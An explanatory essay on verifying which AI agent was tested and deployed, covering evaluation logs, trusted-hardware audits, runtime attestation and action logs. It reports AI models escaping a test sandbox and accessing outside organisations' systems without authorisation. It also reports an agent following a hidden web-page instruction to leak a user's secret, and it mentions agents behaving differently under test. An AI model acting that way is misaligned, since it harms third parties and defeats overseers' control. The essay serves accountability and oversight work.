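The test scores that model providers publish are not enough to evaluate an agent that uses the same model, because the rest of the agent can make the result better or worse. The expense agent's model might spot every duplicate receipt in a chat window, yet the agent could still pay twice because its lookup tool returns only the last 30 days of payments. Or the model might miss half the duplicates, but the filter could still block the payments.

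*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200,000 evaluation results in one format, including some that separate the model from its scaffold. It compares two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, using two versions of Claude Opus. Claude Code cost less with both versions, but its accuracy was substantially higher than CORE-Agent's with one version and lower with the other. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy at different costs. So adding a fixed amount for the scaffold to a model's score does not give the agent's score.

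Safeguards complicate the comparison further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The criteria cover whether the testers examined the released version, which safeguards were active, and what prompts, tools and scaffolding the testers used. If they examined only an earlier version, a full report also estimates how its capabilities differ from those of the released version.

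McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without safeguards. Testing with safeguards describes ordinary use, while testing without them approximates what an attacker could do after getting around them. A model can score lower without safeguards, as OpenAI's o1 did in two tests, perhaps because the training that removed them also damaged the model.

Switching off one of an agent's filters changes the agent's digest, so testers should record the digest of the version they ran. If they copy the official release's digest into a report on a test without filters, the report will match the release's records even though they tested a different version.

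Few reports have been this exact. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. All three came out before STREAM, so they show what developers disclosed without a checklist and may not represent current practice.

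### The test has versions too

The o3 report also shows why the version of the test matters. It used the single-answer form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, recommends a harder form in which the model must find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on that form and o1 scored 35%. A reader with only the first two scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

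A model can get different scores on the same questions. Batzner and colleagues cite scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The scores differed because the testers used different evaluation software.

They also reran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection, on three models. They could not compare the results on one benchmark because their software had picked different examples than the official run did, even though it followed the same recipe. A change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* is a step towards preventing this problem.

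OpenEval, the format that the 2026 paper proposes, requires the benchmark's version. A version number would not have revealed the reordered rows, but a digest of the selected examples would have.

The grader needs the same treatment, especially when it is a language model. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to name the grading model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. They cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and gave them higher scores. A hosted grading model can also change while keeping the same name, as GPT-4o did. An agent's score could then rise between two tests even though the agent and the questions stayed the same.

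### Attempts, failures and later edits

The expense agent made 3 duplicate payments in 1,000 completed attempts, each on a different pair of receipts. A report could present this in three ways:

- 99.7%, if it counts the share of attempts that succeeded
- 100%, if it counts a pair as a success when at least one of the five attempts succeeded
- 98.5%, if it counts a pair as a success only when all five attempts succeeded

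The most generous figure may be reasonable for a coding assistant whose user can discard bad attempts, but the strictest figure is more informative for an agent that sends money. A reader can calculate the strictest figure only if the record contains every attempt.

Crashes can hide failures too. If the expense agent sent a duplicate payment just before one of the 20 crashes, and the testers repeated the run and kept only the new result, the score would not include it. The record should therefore keep the crashed runs as well as the repeats.

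Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does much of this automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log even when an error or interruption stops the test. A retry creates a new log, leaves the old one in place and can reuse completed samples. When a tester corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score and records the tester's name and reason.

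The full list of fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* covers most of the expense agent's table. It includes the task version, software packages, attempts per sample, limits, errors and the type of sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs). It also includes fields for settings that the testers changed during the run and for samples in which a fallback model replaced the intended one. Without these fields, a reader might attribute every answer to the model named at the top of the log.

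The log is weaker at identifying exactly what the testers used. It records the commit of the test code and flags any uncommitted changes, in which case the commit does not fully identify the code. It lists the model by name and the dataset by name, location and sample identifiers, but has no field for a digest of either. The log is also an ordinary file, so somebody could alter it without using the editing function. A testing team can fix both problems by putting the agent's manifest digest in Inspect's free-form metadata field, then signing a digest of the finished log.

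### What the reporting formats add

An Inspect log is for the people who ran the test. Results are shared with outsiders in other formats, and much of the detail is lost. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, the service that ran the model (the inference platform) was unknown for 98% of results. About 71% of the results came from a single source of data on academic papers, so the 98% figure mostly reflects what researchers publish, and they may have kept better logs themselves.

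The Every Eval Ever format accepts incomplete records because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. It requires the model's name and the record's creation date, but the date of the test is optional. A provenance check needs the test date more than the creation date, because if a tester used an alias, the test date may be the only clue to which model answered. The format's converter for Inspect logs can sometimes recover more information. For example, it can replace the name "gpt-4o-mini" with a dated snapshot name if the model's responses included one.

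In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of an audit: who the auditors were, who paid them, what access they had and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the auditors evaluated but only 0.35 for access and resources, a category that includes whether the auditors tested with safeguards.

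An audit card also includes *obsolescence criteria*, the conditions under which the result no longer applies, such as further training or a changed component. These criteria help with the unsettled question of which changes to an agent are material. The expense agent's testers could write that any new payment tool voids their result but a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt does not. This would still be a judgement, but they would make it before anyone had a commercial reason to keep using an old certificate.

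*EIO-Agents* describes a format for recording how evidence supports a verdict. The format separates evidence of what the agent did from evidence of what happened to it. If a user slips a malicious instruction into a receipt, the receipt proves that someone attempted an attack, but only the agent's own output, a tool call or a changed account balance can prove that the agent obeyed. The paper's author is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the vendor that maintains the format and whose testing software produced the reference examples.

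The format then computes a recommendation of pass, review or block. A failure leads to "block" only if code or a human established it from suitable evidence, or if the deployer had declared the use prohibited. A panel of language models can trigger a review but not a block, even if the models all agree. This is a sensible precaution against graders that invent evidence, but harms that only a model can detect will have to wait for a human decision.

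Anyone with the underlying evidence can regenerate an *EIO-Agents* record and compare digests. In one demonstration, the checker detected a record in which somebody had changed "block" to "pass". But the check cannot show that the evidence came from a real run, and signatures are only planned.

| Format | Most useful for | Main gap for a provenance check |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's Inspect log | Reconstructing a run in detail | No dedicated digest for the model or dataset |
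| Every Eval Ever, from Batzner and colleagues | Comparing results from many sources | Most settings are optional |
| STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues | Reporting the tested version, safeguards and methods | Covers chemical and biological benchmarks only |
| Audit Cards, from Staufer and colleagues | Judging the auditors' independence and access | Describes circumstances in prose |
| *EIO-Agents* | Tracing a verdict back to its evidence | No signatures yet |

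These formats complement each other, and a company could use several for one test. But a tester could fill in any of them dishonestly.

### Running the audit inside trusted hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need to trust the tester by having the computer that runs the test sign the result. The design also accounts for what each side wants to keep private. A model provider does not want to hand over its weights, and an auditor does not want to reveal test questions that the provider could train the model to answer. Each side therefore checks what software a trusted execution environment (TEE) has loaded, then sends the TEE encrypted files that the other side cannot read.

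The process has three stages:

1. **Preparing the model.** The provider uploads the full model, *M*. The TEE compresses it into a smaller version, *Q*, by quantizing it. It then signs an attestation that links the digest of *M* to the digest of *Q*.
2. **Running the audit.** The provider uploads *Q*, and the auditor uploads the audit code and test data, *T*. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall result, *R*. It publishes an attestation that ties *R* to the digests of *Q* and *T* in a transparency log.
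3. **Serving answers.** A fresh TEE fetches the attestations and loads the model. If the model's digest differs from the audited one, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, each user receives an answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and *R*.

A user who receives a dangerous answer can take the last attestation to a regulator as evidence that an audited model produced the answer, so the provider could not plausibly blame a different model.

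The guarantee has limits. Everyone must trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is Amazon, and Amazon is also the cloud provider. A poor test still gets a valid attestation. The TEE releases only an overall result, so outsiders cannot see which questions the model failed, the detail OpenEval aims to publish. The threat model excludes denial-of-service attacks, so a provider that controls the machine might cut its connection before a bad result reaches the log. Auditors should therefore record every audit that starts, including those that never report a result.

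Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarising, and ToxicChat for how often the model produced toxic responses. They compared the TEE with two ordinary processor setups and a graphics chip (GPU). The TEE and the ordinary processors ran the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, while the GPU ran it at 16 bits.

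| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The TEE cost $5.80 against the GPU's $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The headline figure of 21.7 times given by Schnabl and colleagues compares an ordinary processor *without* a TEE to the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). Adding the TEE multiplies the cost by another 2.2. Most of the extra expense therefore comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, not from the security.

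The TEE's slow speed would be a bigger obstacle for agents, which often produce long chains of text and tool calls. Generating 10,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half in the TEE and 50 seconds on the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a version using GPUs with TEE support could cut the overhead to about five times. They also noted that the technology did not yet support several GPUs working together, which the largest models need. The prototype shows that the method works for small models, but not how much overhead auditing a frontier model would involve.

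### What an audit of a compressed model shows about the full one

The preparation stage proves that *Q* came from *M* through a known compression program. Schnabl and colleagues argue that a provider can then deploy *M* and present the audit of *Q* as a valid approximation of an audit of *M*. This is the weakest step in the design, because deriving *Q* from *M* does not guarantee that the two behave similarly.

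In their trial, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. Compression may not explain the whole gap, since the two setups also used different software and amounts of context. In a separate comparison outside the TEE, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit model scored 57.5%, counting only answers that followed the required format. That comparison did not include the 16-bit model.

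If an auditor tests a compressed model to show that the full model lacks a dangerous ability, the compressed model's slightly worse performance could give false reassurance. The toxicity rates are closer, at 2.4% and 2.6% (12 and 13 responses out of 500), but with so few toxic responses the test could easily miss a real difference. Two models with the same rate may also fail on different prompts.

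A provider can avoid the problem by serving the compressed model that the auditor tested. If it serves the full model, the record should state that the result came from *Q*, and the auditor should run at least part of the test on both versions.

Extending this method from a model to an agent is also a larger step, since the trial involved no tools or permissions. To audit the expense agent this way, the company would load the agent's whole container into the TEE with a simulated bank, and have the TEE sign the manifest digest. This seems feasible, but if the agent called a hosted model, the TEE could attest only to the requests and responses, not to the model's weights.

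### Proofs without trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the private inputs. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that a model with a particular digest scored 90% on a test without revealing the weights, and nobody would have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The obstacle is the amount of computation. In *LAMINATOR*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) cite a proof of training that took 72 seconds for one pass through about 262,000 records, and that was for logistic regression, a far simpler method than a language model. They add that these proofs handle some neural network functions poorly. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for running a model as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. Both groups were promoting TEEs as the alternative, and faster proof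 systems may have appeared since.

Duddu and colleagues use a TEE to produce verifiable *model cards*, the short documents in which providers describe their models. The TEE measures a property such as accuracy and signs the result together with the identity of the model and test data. For claims that can't be computed, such as where a dataset came from, the design relies on signed certificates from outside organisations, so a verifier still has to decide which organisations to trust.

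### When the environment record is false

A TEE can hash a model or a test set because both are files. The environment around a test is harder to specify precisely, and in 2026 several AI companies discovered that their test environments differed from what they had believed.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests. The review found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

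Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all the test environments. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

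An evaluation record based on the test's instructions would have correctly listed "safeguards off" but incorrectly listed "no internet access". A signature would not have exposed the error, because the signer would have believed both entries. A digest of the instructions would not have exposed it either, because a digest identifies the exact text but does not show whether it is true.

Correcting the record afterwards was also laborious. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no further cases of similar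 or greater severity.

Testers could make the environment entry more reliable by measuring network access. A small program inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address before the test begins, and the network equipment can log every outgoing connection during the run. The logging is necessary because an environment can be closed at the start and open by the end, as OpenAI's was. A company could then find the affected runs by searching the logs for connections instead of reading transcripts for hints of them.

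The record should also separate what the testers intended and what they told the agent from what was true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents with a UK AISI test in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet. An entry that said only "internet access: yes" would be accurate in both cases but would not show whether the access was planned or a mistake.

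What the testers told the agent affects how to interpret its behaviour. Breaking into a computer may be a crime, but in a simulation it is the assigned task. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and it does not treat the false instructions as a complete excuse. To assess that judgement, an outside reader would need the exact instructions, the connection logs and any signs available to the model that its targets were real.

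## How a deployment record shows what is running

The company behind the expense agent can log the agent's manifest digest at every start, but for the hosted model, the digest covers only a name. The company therefore also needs evidence of which model answered its requests. The model name that the provider returns with each response is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found no public way for a caller to check that name against the weights, system prompt and filters in use.

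### Names that move, and names that differ between hosts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over nineteen months and ten documented releases, the name referred to a series of different models. When DeepSeek released version 2.5, it pointed a second name, "deepseek-coder", to the same model so that customers' existing programs would keep working.

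DeepSeek listed these changes in its public release notes. A customer who had logged the time of each request could use the notes to look up which model had handled it, but the name "deepseek-chat" alone was not enough. Even the time is ambiguous around a switch, since a rollout may take a day, as GPT-4o's did.

The company should log both the model name it requested and the model name it received, because they can differ. For example, Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

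The same model name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. If the testers reached the expense agent's model through OpenAI and the company runs it through Azure, the live agent might refuse receipts that it accepted in testing. Numerical precision can differ too. Together AI says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

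Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10. Bedrock kept a version of Cohere's Command R for eleven months after Cohere retired it. A developer's retirement notice therefore does not show that an agent has stopped using the model. The deployment record should name both the model and the host, and include any filters and precision the host discloses.

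### OpenAI's system fingerprint

Each response from OpenAI's older programming interface includes a short code, the `system_fingerprint`, which is more specific than a name. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable identifier. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 from each of six OpenAI model names. They sent requests in batches of 100 from one account at one US address, always with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. Because they held everything on their side constant, any variation in the codes had to come from OpenAI's side.

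| Model name | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o, alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the steadiest of the four dated snapshots returned 37 different codes in two months.

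The code can change without any change in behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the code, but a backend includes hardware and serving software as well as a model. If OpenAI spreads its traffic over many groups of servers, each with its own code, a caller would see dozens of codes even if every group held identical weights. A constant code is also weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same, because outsiders do not know whether a new safety filter would change the code.

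Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that an evaluation claim cannot be tied to the code, even for a dated snapshot. That seems right, since a customer who reran the tests at every new code would be testing constantly. But they counted codes without comparing answers, so the study does not show that any snapshot began to behave differently. In their terms, it shows that the configuration changed, but not that it became materially different.

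The codes do carry some information. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, or 88.3% of the alias's codes and 94.0% of the snapshot's. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed that snapshot as the alias's target at the time. "gpt-4.1" likewise shared 156 codes with its own dated snapshot. The codes for the May and November 2024 snapshots never appeared under another name. If a November code had started appearing under "gpt-4o", a customer would have had good reason to suspect that OpenAI had moved the alias.

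Customers are losing even this clue. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface does not return it.

### Hashes that the host supplies

Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each deployed model version by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link to a fixed version among the nine providers and seven hosts they studied. They think an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the host is serving the same bytes.

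A caller who sends Replicate a request with a hash cannot verify that the hash matches the files that produced the answer, because the caller never sees those files. To recompute the hash, the caller would need a copy of everything that Replicate hashed. Even if the result matched, it would not show that Replicate's servers had loaded the same files when they answered the request.

The hash is still much better than an alias. A provider can point an alias at a new model by mistake or for convenience, but Replicate cannot do that with an existing hash. If it knowingly ran something else, it would be breaking a precise promise, and an auditor with access to its servers could prove it. Content hashes therefore provide most of what a customer needs if they think the host is honest but might change the model. If they doubt the host's honesty, they need evidence from a source that the host cannot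 rewrite.

### How runtime attestation works

*Runtime attestation* gets that evidence from the hardware. Suppose the company runs the expense agent's container on a machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE), and a remote auditor wants to know what the machine has loaded.

1. **Measure the software.** As the machine starts, it takes a digest of each component that it loads, from the firmware to the container, and adds it to a protected register. Software cannot simply overwrite the register. Each addition hashes the old value together with the new digest, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
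2. **Send a fresh number.** The auditor sends a random number that nobody has used before, called a *nonce*.
3. **Sign.** The hardware signs the register values and the nonce with a protected key. The signed result is a *quote*.
4. **Check the quote.** The auditor checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the nonce is the one they sent. Without the nonce, the company could replay a quote from last month.
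5. **Compare with the expected values.** The auditor compares the registers with *reference values*, the digests that the approved software should produce.

The reference values must come from outside the machine being examined. For the expense agent, the natural source is the build record, whose subject is the digest of the finished container image. Without reference values, the auditor would know the digest of the software the machine had loaded but not which software it was.

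Ristea and Mavroudis write that attestation gives a stable identifier because any change to the measured configuration produces a different report. They add that the verifier must still trust the provider to set the system up correctly, and that the method does not protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation process.

The auditor must also check that the machine answering requests is the one that produced the quote. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay attack in which an attacker presents a genuine quote from one machine while handling the traffic on another. The defence is to put a digest of the connection's public key inside the quote. The user's software then checks that it has connected to the holder of that key.

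This defence fails in many ordinary networks. Large services often put a load balancer or web firewall in front of their servers, which decrypts the traffic and opens a new connection to the server behind it. The user then sees the intermediary's key instead of the attested machine's. To avoid this, the operator can use a simpler load balancer that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, or set up a second encrypted channel inside the first.

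### An agent's action tied to a quote

A quote describes a machine, but an auditor often starts from an agent's action. Sokolov (2026) links the two in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The experiment began with a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. Sokolov hashed the outcome together with a fresh nonce and included the hash in the signed quote. One of the quote's registers represented the model.

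Sokolov then tried four cases. With the expected model entry and a fresh nonce, the check passed. With a different model entry, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference values. An old quote failed the freshness check against a new nonce. A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote failed too, because the quote contained the hash of the original outcome.

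These results show that the protocol works as designed, but they are not evidence about a real deployment. The experiment ran on one workstation, with a program that imitates a security chip and a synthetic action record. The most important limitation for a provenance check is that Sokolov used a tagged digest instead of hashing a model file, so the check would have passed whatever weights were on the disk. Sokolov acknowledges these limitations and names a study with real hardware and a properly measured model as the next step.

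Hashing the weights would still leave a smaller gap, because an auditor could not confirm the outcome by running the model again, even though the quote would show that it came from software on the attested machine. Most agents choose their words partly at random, and small rounding differences between parallel calculations can change the output even with the same random seed.

### Weights, prompts and changes after start-up

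The framework by Spina and colleagues, a May 2026 draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two security companies, describes how to measure a real model. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at every start would take too long. The framework instead has the operator store the weights under authenticated encryption, a method in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds almost no time. The operator should also record the resulting digest.

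The framework recommends keeping prompts, filter rules and safety policies in separate files, which the machine hashes as it loads them. An auditor can then see which file has changed, as with separate digests in a manifest. Software that the agent fetches or generates while running is harder to record. This problem is common because much AI software is written in Python, which can load new code at any time.

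Spina and colleagues mainly object that most attestation checks a machine only once, usually at start-up, so the result stays the same if an attacker gets in later. Their framework adds repeated checks while the system is running. The machine compares key parts of the operating system with their original state, and new programs and outgoing connections with lists of what the operator allows. The operator can list the document collections an agent may search, so that a connection to an unlisted source would raise an alert.

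Repeated checks would miss some attacks. If a receipt contained a hidden instruction and the expense agent obeyed it by sending a payment through the usual connection to the bank, every measurement would still match. The framework places prompt injection of this kind outside the scope of infrastructure attestation.

### The "lying publisher" and the time between checks

In the framework, a component called the *publisher* sends the result of each check to the organisations that rely on it. An attacker might take over the publisher, a danger that Spina and colleagues call the "lying publisher" problem. The attacker could then hold back a failure, replay an old pass or alter the evidence.

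The framework has a defence against each. The publisher cannot forge the TEE's signature on the evidence it forwards. Every message has a number higher than the one before, so the recipient can reject an old pass. If messages stop, the recipient treats the machine as untrusted. The results also go into a public transparency log, where anyone can compare them with what the publisher sent.

The publisher signs its messages with its own key, so the recipient has to check both that signature and the TEE's signature on the evidence inside. For the log to expose suppressed failures, results have to reach it without going through the publisher. Otherwise, the publisher could leave the same failure out of both its messages and the log.

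The framework suggests repeating the checks every 60 seconds by default and recommends treating silence as a failure after twice the interval (two minutes by default). Operators can choose other values but must disclose the interval, so that others can judge how old a result may be. After a restart, the verifier must begin again without carrying over trust from the previous session.

The right interval between checks depends on how much damage an agent can do in that time. With one check a minute, an expense agent that sent one payment a second could send 60 payments between an attacker taking over and the next check. The framework also supports checks on demand, which suit this agent better than a very short interval. The company could require a fresh check before any payment above a certain amount and keep the routine checks at one a minute.

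### Reading a TRACE record

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification that puts much of this evidence into one signed record. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this does not show how many agents use TRACE, because automated systems may download a package many times.

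The sample record published with version 0.1.1 of *TRACE*, a developer preview from June 2026, describes a payments agent much like the expense agent.

| Field | Content of the sample | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and time | TRACE version 0.1 and a time of issue | Choose the right rules and judge the record's age |
| Subject | The production copy of a payments agent | See which agent the record is about |
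| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a version and a digest of its weights | Compare the digest with another record, if its source is reliable |
| Runtime | AMD's TEE technology and a measurement of the loaded software | Compare the measurement with reference values |
| Policy | Digest and version of the agent's rules, in "enforce" mode | Compare the rules with the approved ones |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Little, since this is a label |
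| Tool transcript | A digest and a count of three calls | Check a transcript obtained elsewhere |
| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, the builder and a digest | Find the build record |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the name of the service that checked the evidence | Decide whether to trust that service |
| Transparency | An entry in a public registry | Confirm that the issuer logged the record |
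| Key | A public key | Check signatures made with the matching private key |

The values are placeholders and aren't fully consistent. The time of issue works out to June 23, 2025, but the registry entry dates from June 23, 2026. A verifier that checked freshness would have to reject the sample.

The record links a running agent to its build but not to its tests. The sample has no field for evaluation results, and the Linux Foundation did not include them in its August description of what a record binds together: runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool usage. The "appraisal" field contains a verdict on the hardware evidence, not a test result. To find out whether the payments agent had passed its tests, someone would have to find a separate evaluation record and match the digests.

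The sample also lacks a separate entry for the system prompt. The policy digest or the runtime measurement might cover the prompt, depending on where the operator keeps it.

The digest of Claude's weights is the most doubtful entry. Only Anthropic, or a cloud host that holds the weights, could supply it. The company's own TEE cannot measure a model that runs elsewhere, and signing a manually entered digest would not show that it matches the running model. The project's statement that each field is "independently verifiable" is therefore wrong for a closed model, at least without the provider's help.

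The provider could help by running the model in its own TEE and attesting to the digest of the weights it loaded. The company could then copy that evidence into its record. The digest would reveal nothing about the weights, but an auditor could check whether the same digest appeared in the evaluation record. This is now a realistic prospect. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points to an existing Microsoft service that runs models inside TEEs and to similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. These services are meant to keep users' prompts private, so a provider would have to decide to publish the weights' digest as well.

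OPAQUE presents TRACE as an answer to incidents like the July escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the company argued that documented policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. This is true, but the models escaped through an unknown flaw in the software. The approved version had the same flaw, so a measurement of the software would have matched its reference value.

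### Logs of what the agent did

An agent with the right configuration can still pay the same receipt twice. To find out what it did, an investigator needs an *action log*, a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

Several draft standards would give these logs a common form. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record with separate entries for users' messages, the model's replies, its reasoning, each tool call, each result, and system events such as a change to the prompt. One stated aim is to let investigators detect an agent that performs differently in tests and in service, which requires logs from both in the same format. The record identifies the model by name and can include the commit of the code. It has no dedicated field for a manifest digest, but it accepts extra fields, so the company could add one. That version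 of the draft expired in August 2026.

Another draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), links log entries in a chain, so that each entry depends on a hash of the one before it. If somebody changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. But an operator that holds the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. Signatures, which are optional in this format, don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key. To make such changes detectable, someone outside the company has to keep a copy of a recent hash. A draft on the IETF's website goes further by giving the whole log to an independent service, although the operator still captures and signs each entry.

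An operator that captures the entries can also leave some out. Shiina and colleagues address this for one kind of action, sending a user's data outside the TEE. Their system runs the agent in one TEE and the log in another. The agent's software sends data out only after it has written the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to the log, and the log has confirmed the entry. Attestation lets the user verify that the agent is running software with this rule built in.

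In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent followed the instruction and gave the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing message, including the secret.

A dishonest provider might keep two logs, one for the agent to write to and a cleaner one to show to users. Both could run the approved software and pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues prevent this by giving each log its own key. The user gets the key from the attested agent before sending any data and later checks that the log they are reading has the same key.

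In a test of the system on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip with AppWorld, a set of agent tasks that involve frequent calls to outside services, logging each disclosure before it was made added only 0.44% to the time the tasks took. Users still have to review the software themselves or trust an auditor who has, and somebody has to read the log.

The expense company has a simpler check for payments, its most important action. The bank keeps its own list of payments, which the company cannot edit. An auditor can compare that list with the agent's log. If a payment by the agent appears only on the bank's list, the log is incomplete.

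## Comparing the three records step by step

The expense company can now produce a build record from its build platform, an evaluation record from its testers and a deployment record from the machine that runs the agent. An auditor checking whether the three describe the same agent should decide how to judge them before reading any of them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires this for checking any claim about an agent. The claim has to specify its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check, but "The agent that paid expenses on October 14 had the configuration that the testers examined" can be checked once the auditor and the company have also agreed on who may sign each record, how old the deployment record may be, and which differences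 between the tested agent and the live one are acceptable.

### The procedure

1. Verify the signature on each record and confirm that the transparency log contains the record. Set aside any record that fails.
2. Check that each signer was entitled to sign that kind of record. Set aside any record whose signer was not.
3. Compare the manifest digests in the three records. If all three are equal, go to step 5.
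4. If any digests differ, compare the manifests part by part and look up each difference on the list of acceptable ones.
5. Check the times. The build should come before the test and the test before the deployment, and the deployment record should be recent enough.
6. Check that the evaluation covered every part of the deployed agent, and that every entry in the manifest identifies one fixed thing.
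7. Return a verdict:
   - *contradictory* if valid records show a difference that is not on the list
   - *undetermined* if they show no such difference, but a record is missing or the auditor could not complete a check
   - *consistent* if every check passed

"Contradictory" takes priority over "undetermined". If valid records show that the live prompt differs from the tested one, a missing build record does not change that. In *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents, an established violation likewise stands even when an unrelated fact is missing.

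A bad signature leads to "undetermined" because it shows only that the record is unreliable. If a forged record could produce a contradiction, anyone able to submit one could discredit a sound agent. The auditor should still report the forgery. Zhao treats lost records in much the same way in an invented case about a firm whose agent sends emails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, but the approval log for one hour disappears during a storage migration. The verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable" because the approval may have existed, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

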